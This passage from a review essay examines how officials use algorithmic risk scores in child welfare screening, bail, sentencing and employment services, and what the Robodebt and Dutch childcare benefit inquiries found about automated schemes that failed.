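In a large Colorado county, teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether these teams made better choices when they could see a risk score.

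The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the family's history with child protection services and does not take the new allegation into account. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children and about 170 social workers. The trial randomised families, so a child who was reported again normally stayed in the same group. The teams could use the score or ignore it, and they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The investigators who visited families did not have the tool.

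Showing teams the score did not change the overall share of families investigated or lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. Yet children whose teams could see the score went on to have 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

The teams seem to have investigated the same number of families but chosen them better. When the score was available, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Among those they did investigate, the share with injuries found by investigators rose from about 6% to 11%. The teams' notes suggest they chose better because, with the score on screen, they paid more attention to things it left out or did not settle, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved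 workers some effort in piecing together the family's history.

The tool led the teams to investigate some families in place of others. An agency that counted investigations, or checked how closely they tracked the score, would miss this change and conclude that staff were ignoring the tool. The teams kept real authority as well as formal authority, because they used the score to direct their own judgment and did not let it decide the case.

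Such a large fall in injuries is surprising for a tool that barely changed how decisions related to its score. Grimon and Mills limited their analysis of hospital visits to children reported in the trial's first year. They had not planned this restriction in advance, but they got similar results from the full sample. The evidence on why decisions improved is less direct than the evidence on injuries, so a second trial elsewhere would be valuable.

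The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when the score was used. But the size of the change is very uncertain, because only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

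Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The estimates are imprecise, but the decisions teams made with the score compared well with the algorithm's, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped either, because the teams could identify high-scoring children who were in little danger. The benefits advisers in Los Angeles, by contrast, often rejected good advice from a chatbot. One difference is that the social workers had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, whereas the chatbot directly answered the advisers' question.

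A risk score had much less effect in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a defendant's first court appearance whether to require cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial that gave the judge a pretrial risk assessment in only some cases, chosen at random. Seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or defendants' behaviour after release. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as high risk. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might have relied on the score much more.

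### Authority, influence and effort compared

| Trial | Who held formal authority | How far decisions or results moved | What happened to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | Some moved from monitors to procurement officers | Prices fell 9% with autonomy alone | Possibly rose, but fewer delays could also explain the lower prices |
| Peru | Moved from managers to the agency's centre | The algorithm replaced managers' assignments, and on-time completion fell by about 5 points | No clear change in how long analysts took over each finished case |
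| Fribourg | Stayed with caseworkers | Early second meetings rose by about 6 points for people with short predictions | Shifted toward people with short predictions, with no clear change on average |
| Colorado | Stayed with the teams | Same share of families investigated, but apparently a better choice of families | Discussions took about as long, with more attention to what the score left out |
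| Dane County | Stayed with the judge | Little overall change | No clear evidence either way |

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that an agent will work harder once he holds the right to decide. The results from Punjab are consistent with this prediction but hard to interpret because of the monitors' role. The Peruvian trial is less relevant because the analysts never had the right to choose their cases. Their managers lost authority, but the trial did not measure how hard the managers worked.

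Athey and colleagues' model predicts that officials who keep the final say will work less as their software improves. None of these trials found a clear drop in effort, but they are a weak test of the prediction because they compared having a tool with having none, and the Swiss software was too inaccurate for anyone to rely on safely. Another reason is that effort in the model means finding out which option is best, while a second meeting with a job seeker, though it may reveal something new, is mainly a way to help someone whose case the caseworker already knows.

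The Colorado results point to a more basic limit of the model. In Athey's model, the AI and the official look for the same thing, so the official no longer has to look for whatever the AI finds. The Colorado score covered the family's past, and social workers still had to judge the new allegation. If a tool and an official have different information, a better tool may make the official's own work more valuable. An agency could encourage this by giving staff a tool that summarises records and leaving them to judge the facts it does not cover. A system that also read the allegation and suggested a decision would be much closer to the AI in the model, and might give social workers less reason to form their own view.

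Effort may also change more slowly than these trials could detect. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, and its benefits did not noticeably grow or shrink. Peru's analysts worked from the algorithm's lists for only about five months, while their managers still knew them from daily contact and still assigned cases to other analysts. If the agency automated every assignment for several years, managers might lose that knowledge and thus their advantage over the algorithm.

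## Records of decisions made with deployed systems

The randomised trials covered a few offices for a limited time. An agency that has used a tool for years has records of many thousands of decisions, and researchers can count how often officials departed from the tool's advice. Measuring the advice's influence is harder because nobody randomly assigned which officials would see it. Researchers therefore look for variation that arose by chance or accident, such as which judge was on duty or when the software malfunctioned.

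### How often officials override a tool

Officials seem to accept advice to leave people alone much more readily than advice to intervene. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to the NBER's summary of the paper, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

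The pattern is almost the same at the Swedish Public Employment Service, whose algorithm predicts whether a job seeker will find work within six months without help. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that the rest join a programme such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers overrode 9.3% of the recommendations to search alone and 53.7% of the recommendations to join a programme, or about 13.5% overall.

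The 53.7% figure may be too high. The agency has no single record of what each caseworker decided, so Rambjer inferred it partly from whether the job seeker started a programme within three months. A case could therefore count as an override only because the programme started late.

The overall agreement rate of 86.5% is weak evidence of deference, because most of that agreement could arise by chance. The algorithm recommended searching for work alone in about 91% of cases, and caseworkers chose it in about 87%. If caseworkers had ignored the algorithm and chosen that 87% of cases at random, they would still have agreed with it about 80% of the time. The remaining agreement need not come from the recommendation either, since both it and the caseworker's decision can reflect a long history of unemployment.

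Agency rules also account for some of the agreement between caseworkers and the tool. When the tool recommended job search assistance, a coaching programme, the service strongly advised caseworkers not to override it and made them record a reason if they did. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move anyone into the programme whom the tool had not recommended for it. A caseworker who followed the tool may have been obeying the managers who wrote these rules.

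Researchers can compare decisions made before and after a tool was introduced. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool flags a report if a child's predicted risk of foster placement is 18 or higher on a scale of 1 to 20, and staff then need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared 12,680 reports from before the tool with 10,946 from after it.

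Once they had the tool, staff investigated 77% of the reports that qualified for a flag, up from 65% of such reports when they had no score. That increase of 12 percentage points is a better guide to the tool's influence than the 77% compliance rate. Investigations of the remaining reports fell from 61% to 49%, so the tool seems to have shifted staff towards the cases it rated as most dangerous. Something else could have changed at the same time, although decisions had followed a stable pattern for the year and a half before the tool arrived.

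| System and period | Advice | How often officials departed from it | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Release | 12% | Release rates drop sharply where the advice changes |
| Same | Detain | 54% | Same |
| Swedish employment service, 2022 | Search alone | 9.3% | Overall agreement only about 6 points above chance |
| Same | Join a programme | 53.7% | Same |
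| Allegheny hotline, 2016–2017 | Investigate (report qualifies for a flag) | 23% | Investigations rose 12 points after the tool arrived |

The Allegheny figure only approximates an override rate, because a software fault often hid the flag from staff. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges who saw the recommendations of another American bail tool followed them 70% of the time. Because this rate measures agreement, it does not show how many of those decisions the recommendations changed.

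### What a recommendation can change

In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fall sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that cut-off pose almost the same risk, so the recommendation probably explains most of the drop. Whoever chose the cut-off therefore has some real authority over borderline defendants, even though judges override more than half of the recommendations to detain.

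A recommendation may change a judge's decision without telling the judge anything new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the official tool had advised release.

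Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to a needless detention, 2 to a new offence by someone she released, and another 2 to the blame she expects for that offence. She will release a defendant only if the chance of an offence is at most 1/(1 + 2 + 2), or 20%. If a recommendation to release removes the blame, her limit rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. She now releases defendants whose risk is between 20% and 33%, although her estimate of their risk has not changed.

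In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the same mechanism is a danger because officials who fear blame will not contradict a harsh recommendation. Albright's evidence suggests that it can also free judges from excessive caution. Either way, the people who set the threshold for recommending release also decide when a judge is protected from blame. If they set it badly, judges may follow the tool's recommendations for reasons unrelated to the defendant.

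In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States that began showing risk scores to its child protection teams in December 2021. The county never said which scores called for an investigation, but its dashboard gave each score a label and a colour. Reports just above the boundary between "high" and "very high", where the colour changed from orange to red, were more likely to lead to a formal investigation than nearly identical reports just below it. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, so this is modest evidence that staff read the colours as advice.

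The same county could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score slightly reduced follow-up of low-risk reports and moved some families to a less formal assessment, but had no such effect on riskier reports. These effects faded even though staff consulted the tool more over time. Staff may have learned from it, or they may have kept opening it but mostly ignored it.

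This comparison between mornings and afternoons is weak evidence. Timestamps from before the tool arrived were too unreliable to separate the two sessions, so Haim and Vaithianathan could not check whether the sessions already differed. After the tool arrived, morning teams accepted 48% of reports for follow-up and afternoon teams accepted 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if scores reduced follow-up. The reduction in follow-up appears in a smaller sample. Vaithianathan also works at the university centre that helped develop a similar tool for Douglas County, Colorado.

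Judges in Virginia see a score predicting reoffending when they sentence people for serious crimes. In the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that here too judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment.

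The Virginia judges departed from the algorithm's advice in a pattern that suggests they had aims it did not account for. For instance, a judge might think that a young offender deserves a second chance despite a high risk of reoffending. The tool changed who received the longer sentences, but the judges kept enough control that the state did not get the results it might have hoped for.

### Inside the meetings

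The child welfare workers who disregarded middling scores were in Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 team meetings about 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. Those teams were instructed to discuss a report and form an initial view, then look at the score and consider it before making a final decision.

The transcripts record what the same people thought about a case before and after they saw the score, which makes the score's influence unusually easy to observe. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the team's decision. In both, the team had planned to take no further action but changed its mind after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other.

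When the score matched their view, the workers said it sounded about right and moved on. An agency counting agreement would record these cases as successes for the tool, although the tool had changed nothing. Middling scores frustrated the workers, who had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also displayed the share of children at each score who later entered foster care, so the workers could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation, but they discussed only the score.

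When a score contradicted the workers, they looked for reasons why it might be wrong. This is selective adherence, since nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with the team. Some of their reasons were sound. The tool did not use the current allegation, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a recent divorce. Other reasons were mistaken, such as the belief that the tool counted parents' criminal records. The workers had received three hours of training on the tool, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

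Asking people for their own view first protects their independence, but it may also make them reluctant to change that view. Teams that saw the score at the start might have followed it more. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. The meetings were part of a larger trial in which, Eiermann and colleagues note, the score made workers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. This is nearly the opposite of what Haim and Vaithianathan found, so child protection staff's response to a score may depend heavily on their office.

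### Whether overrides improve decisions

An official who overrides a tool may have information the tool lacks, or may be making a mistake that following the tool's advice would have avoided. To find out which is more common, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the official had followed the advice. In bail cases, researchers can't observe both outcomes when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, because nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

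Angelova and colleagues get around this problem by comparing judges, to whom the city assigned defendants more or less at random. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 17% of those she releases miss court or get arrested again. At the same release rate, the algorithm would free the 80% with the lowest scores. She detained some of those people, but other judges, who saw similar defendants, released more of them. If misconduct was 13% among those released by judges who freed 80% of the low-score group, and 14% for judges who freed 90%, then extending the line to full release gives an estimate of 15% for the algorithm, 2 points lower than the judge's rate.

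The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it measures only whether a judge picks the right people to release and does not penalise her for being lenient. It depends on extending the line correctly, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other curves and with a method that only sets limits on the missing outcomes.

By this measure, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The sample had only 62 judges, according to *Man and machine*, so the group that beat the algorithm was very small.

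The good judges would be hard to identify from their personnel files or override rates. They had about as much experience as the other judges and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency that restricted all judges who often override the algorithm would restrict both good and bad ones.

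The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which says little about whether someone will misbehave. They also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

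Rambjer applied the same method in Sweden, where job seekers book a time slot online and cannot choose their caseworker. A caseworker who is good at judging who needs help will leave the most employable people to search alone, so more of that group should find work. Among those left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen them. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, though the average caseworker did better than a random draw by about 0.5 points.

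That sacrifice might be sensible if caseworkers were giving programme places to the people who would benefit most, who need not be those with the worst prospects. Rambjer tested this by comparing job seekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low override rates. Moving from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect at twelve months was smaller and could be due to chance. Training can keep people out of work at first and help them later, so a longer follow-up might show better results from the overrides.

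A single override rate combines decisions made for different reasons. Some of the Swedish overrides clearly used good information. When caseworkers overrode a recommendation of job search assistance because the person already had some work or was about to start a job, the employment rate was 23.5 percentage points above the average that Rambjer expected for job seekers searching alone. When they simply judged that the person had good prospects, it was 6.8 points above that average. When they overrode the recommendation because the job seeker had refused the programme, it was 32 points below.

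The agency also weakened its own algorithm by varying the cut-off for a programme according to how long someone had been unemployed, which shifted places away from recently unemployed people at high risk. The original scores beat a random draw by 2.8 points, but the recommendations based on these cut-offs beat it by only 1.8. This one-point loss was nearly as large as the loss from caseworkers' overrides, and it came from a management decision that no caseworker could reverse across the service.

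### The software fault in Allegheny County

The hotline study gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. For some time after Allegheny County introduced its tool, a fault fed it wrong data. For instance, database queries returned zeros for families that had a record, so the score shown to staff was sometimes wrong. Fogliato and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and examined what staff had done when they saw a wrong one.

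Staff investigated reports whose scores were too low more often than others with the same correct score. If they had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have investigated fewer of these reports. The families they investigated were also more likely to receive services afterwards, which suggests that the investigations were worthwhile. When a report should have carried a flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared.

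There was one sign of automation bias. In 41 cases the fault wrongly produced a flag. Staff investigated these reports more often than similar unflagged ones, and the families were less likely to need services. Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint because there were so few cases. Still, the result is plausible, since staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag but not to override an ordinary score.

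The fault did not affect reports at random, which limits what the comparison can prove. Reports whose scores were too low may have been more serious in ways that the correct score also missed, and staff may have responded to that seriousness without noticing an error. If so, they were still not simply following the displayed score, but the comparison would not show that they could recognise a wrong one.

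The staff were also well placed to catch the tool's errors. They could still open the correct records and see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a case study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived. As senior staff leave, an agency may lose the people best able to catch such errors.

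Officials do not always catch errors, even when no computer is involved. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes led to wrong recommendations. Judges were more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

### Why the answers differ

The bail and hotline findings conflict less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether all of a judge's overrides together did more good than harm. People can be more likely to override a wrong score than a sound one and still do more harm than good overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and staff override 60 of those and 180 of the 900 sound ones. They are three times as likely to override a wrong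 score as a sound one, but three-quarters of their overrides reject sound scores.

Whether those 180 overrides do harm depends on what else the staff know. A hotline worker has heard the caller's allegation, which the score leaves out, and this is probably more useful than most of what a judge can learn from a short hearing. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills fits this explanation, because social workers there made better decisions when they used the score alongside facts it did not cover. But the weaker bail judges also had private information and it made their decisions worse, so extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter.

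Officials could learn from feedback, but they get little of it. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't find out whether a jailed defendant would have committed one. Swedish caseworkers have no clients of their own, and people who join a programme move to a local office, so a caseworker may seldom learn how an override turned out. The hotline staff could check a score more quickly by comparing it with the family's records. That check would catch a calculation error like the one in Allegheny, but it would be much less useful for revealing a flaw in what the model was built to predict.

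The choice of outcome also matters, and the measure used for bail is the most convincing of the three. Under American bail law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to judge them by misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent crime or only missed court dates. The Swedish service aims both to help those most in need and to raise employment, and its caseworkers did worse on both measures in the short run. At the hotline, success meant that a family went on to receive services. The county itself decides whether a family receives them, and the outcome is known only for reports that staff chose to investigate.

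A government may also want overrides to reduce disparities between groups. The Swedish algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a wider gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers' overrides narrowed the gap by changing the rates to 15.3% and 12.7%, but they lowered employment among natives and did not measurably change it among immigrants. In Allegheny County, staff using the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the score alone had decided, they would have investigated 66% and 51%.

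In New York City, discretion seems to have had the opposite effect. Hell Gate, a local news site, reports on a Data Collaborative for Justice study of cases in which the city's tool recommended release. Among defendants in these cases who faced violent felony charges, judges set bail for Black people at a rate 51% higher than for white people. Human discretion can therefore reduce a tool's disparities or add new ones, and to know which is happening, an agency needs to compare its final decisions with the tool's advice for each group.

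The stronger evidence suggests that unrestricted overrides reduce accuracy, at least where the algorithm predicts the outcome that matters under the law. The bail and Swedish studies cover every kind of override and use chance assignment, while the hotline study covers one unusual fault that did not occur at random. But requiring officials to always follow the algorithm would have prevented the best judges from improving on it and the Allegheny staff from correcting scores calculated with records missing.

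Haim and Vaithianathan suggest, as a compromise, that staff investigate every high-risk report unless they give a reason not to. Asking for reasons seems useful in light of the Swedish records, because the agency could then allow overrides for people who have found a job and discourage overrides made only because someone refused. But any such rule shifts some real authority from staff to whoever sets the threshold. The mistaken flags in Allegheny County also suggest that staff may follow the tool when it is wrong if overriding it takes extra effort.

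## Inquiries into automated programmes that failed

Agency records show how often officials follow a tool, but not who chose it or what those people knew about its faults. A public inquiry can find out, because it can make a government hand over its emails, drafts and legal advice. Inquiries have done this for two benefit programmes, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare allowance.

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services launched in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

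### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department used annual earnings figures from the tax office. The scheme spread each person's figure evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13. The year's earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefit, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 every fortnight. To calculate the error in dollars, assume a benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150.

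| Per fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,525. The tax office's figure and the division are both correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the money arrived in equal amounts each fortnight.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme accepted that averaging was legitimate where other evidence showed a regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Officials had previously rarely used averaging, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The department had early evidence that averaging alone was unreliable. Its 2014 analysis found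 that just over 95% of debts calculated this way differed from the amount staff worked out by hand.

Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about robodebt's use of income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### Who controlled a debt

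Staff handled the first cases by hand, and in July 2016 the department moved the work to an online system. People whose figures did not match received a written request to confirm or correct their income. If they did not, the system could apply the average and raise a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

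The department already knew from a 2015 pilot that many people would not answer. About 60% of the 2,600 recipients in the pilot did not respond when it tried to contact them. If the full scheme followed the same pattern, the most important decision was what the system should do when someone did not reply. Under Robodebt, the result was a debt, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model nothing happens when neither side knows the facts.

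People who did respond had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand those documents itself. Recipients therefore had to do the caseworker's investigating but could not decide the outcome. The head of the department still held formal authority to raise a debt, but real authority over most cases had moved to the people who wrote the rule for missing evidence.

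In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, required a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging income. The department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years, according to the Attorney-General's Department. An employee who has no payslips and is told to use the average can check the arithmetic but has little else to decide.

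The department defended the system by saying that about 80% of its initial letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy. A debt based on averaging may itself be false, so the real error rate could have been far higher than 20%.

### What Cabinet approved

The idea came from a compliance branch in Human Services that was under pressure to find more overpayments. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

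In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief stating that the proposal needed a change in the law. The following month the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. By then officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging, and the submission stated that the method for calculating overpayments would not change.

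The Royal Commission concluded that this was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the proposal's history. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Human Services, had acted deliberately, and that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, knew the submission was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell told the commission that her failure to correct it was an oversight.

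Cabinet had the right to approve or reject the scheme, but the officials who drafted the submission controlled what most cabinet members knew. This resembles the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe, except that the officials were not pushing a favourite project against the minister's wishes. The commission found that the proposal closely matched what Morrison had asked for in public and in private, and that pressure to deliver savings helps explain why he did not get frank advice. Aghion and Tirole warned that subordinates will not propose schemes their superior dislikes, whereas these officials proposed a scheme the minister liked and left out the objection to it.

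Officials chose the method and hid its main defect, but ministers had set the goal and made it clear that they did not want obstacles. It is therefore too simple to say that officials took control from ministers.

### Where the warnings stopped

The scheme ran for more than four years despite repeated warnings. These are some of the ones the Royal Commission traced:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
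|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyer doubts that averaging is lawful | Cabinet submission does not mention averaging |
| 2015 | Pilot finds that most people do not respond | A manager stops the written brief to the head of the department |
| 2016–17 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor reports that staff cannot investigate cases properly | Her concerns reach Campbell, who does not engage with them |
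| March 2017 | Tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful in one case | The department does not appeal, and continues averaging |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PwC draft a critical report | Campbell decides that PwC should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers send draft advice on averaging | Officials never have it finalised |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gives an opinion | The minister learns of it five weeks later, and averaging stops in November |

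The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, had the best chance to break this pattern when he investigated in early 2017. Officials at Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They later sent it with new advice that reached a more convenient conclusion, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet their concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on a letter in which the head of Social Services said the scheme complied with the law, and both departments then used his report to defend the scheme.

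Later ministers received the same account. Officials told Michael Keenan, who took over Human Services in December 2017, that the scheme had a "sound" legal basis and the Ombudsman's endorsement. The commission still blamed him for not checking, because he knew that averaging could produce wrong debts.

Courts and tribunals had the power to stop an unlawful debt, but only if someone brought them a case. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule applied to everyone else's. Its first-level decisions were not routinely published, so other recipients could not easily use them. The commission found that when two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

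The scheme closed in June 2020. The government had expected it to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement with the scheme's victims, according to SBS. Demands for money they did not owe had caused people distress. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and it was confident that there were other such deaths.

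### Findings against individuals

The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, partly because it did not expect to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. By then a separate inquiry had found that seven current and former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven more cases were still open. A former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

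The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the six people investigated. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted over these findings, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence is too weak.

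The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Royal Commission judged him more harshly, but the two bodies were answering different questions, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

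### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch case, officials did look at individual files. The tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From April 2013 to July 2020, it used a machine-learning model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications, according to the AI Incident Database.

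From at least March 2016, the model gave higher scores to people with low incomes, according to NL Times. It also gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported, citing research by Amnesty International. Officials were therefore more likely to review the paperwork of poor families and families without Dutch citizenship.

The official knew that an application needed checking but did not know why the model had picked it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) criticises this lack of explanation. An official who knew that citizenship had raised the score could have discounted it. Without a reason, the official had to resolve a suspicion with nothing specific to look for. In the British advances system, the random control group gives caseworkers less reason to treat a referral as suspicious.

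The law and the way people applied it mainly determined what happened next. The tax authority took the legislation to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, so an official who thought the result absurd faced contrary rulings from that court.

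Managers made matters worse by treating groups of parents as suspects. In 2014 a fraud team at the Dutch tax authority stopped the allowances of hundreds of families because they used the same childminding agency. The tax authority also denied payment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

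Discrimination also occurred outside the model. The Dutch data protection authority found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality, which it should have deleted in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Pinsent Masons notes that the tax authority had used nationality data to fight organised fraud as well as to score applications. The regulator later fined it €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

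### Separating the model from the rules

The tax authority wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty and more than a thousand children went into foster care, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Not all of this harm can be attributed to the model, because it selected whom to check but did not set what they had to repay.

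A made-up example can separate the two. There are two groups of 1,000 families, and every family receives €10,000 a year. In both groups, 10% of families have made a mistake worth €100, and officials find every mistake in the files they check. The model sends them 30% of the files from group A and 10% from group B. Random selection would send them 20% from each.

| Selection and repayment rule | Group A repays | Group B repays | Total |
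|---|---|---|---|
| Random, repay the mistake | €2,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Model, repay the mistake | €3,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Random, repay everything | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Model, repay everything | €300,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |

The strict rule makes the total 100 times larger, and the model makes group A pay three times as much as group B. Removing the model would have spread the harm more fairly without reducing it. Replacing the rule would still have left group A with three times as many checks as group B, but each mistake would have cost a family €100 instead of €10,000. In practice the effects of the rule and the model were harder to separate, because a model trained on past findings of error can also reproduce the prejudices of the people who made those findings.

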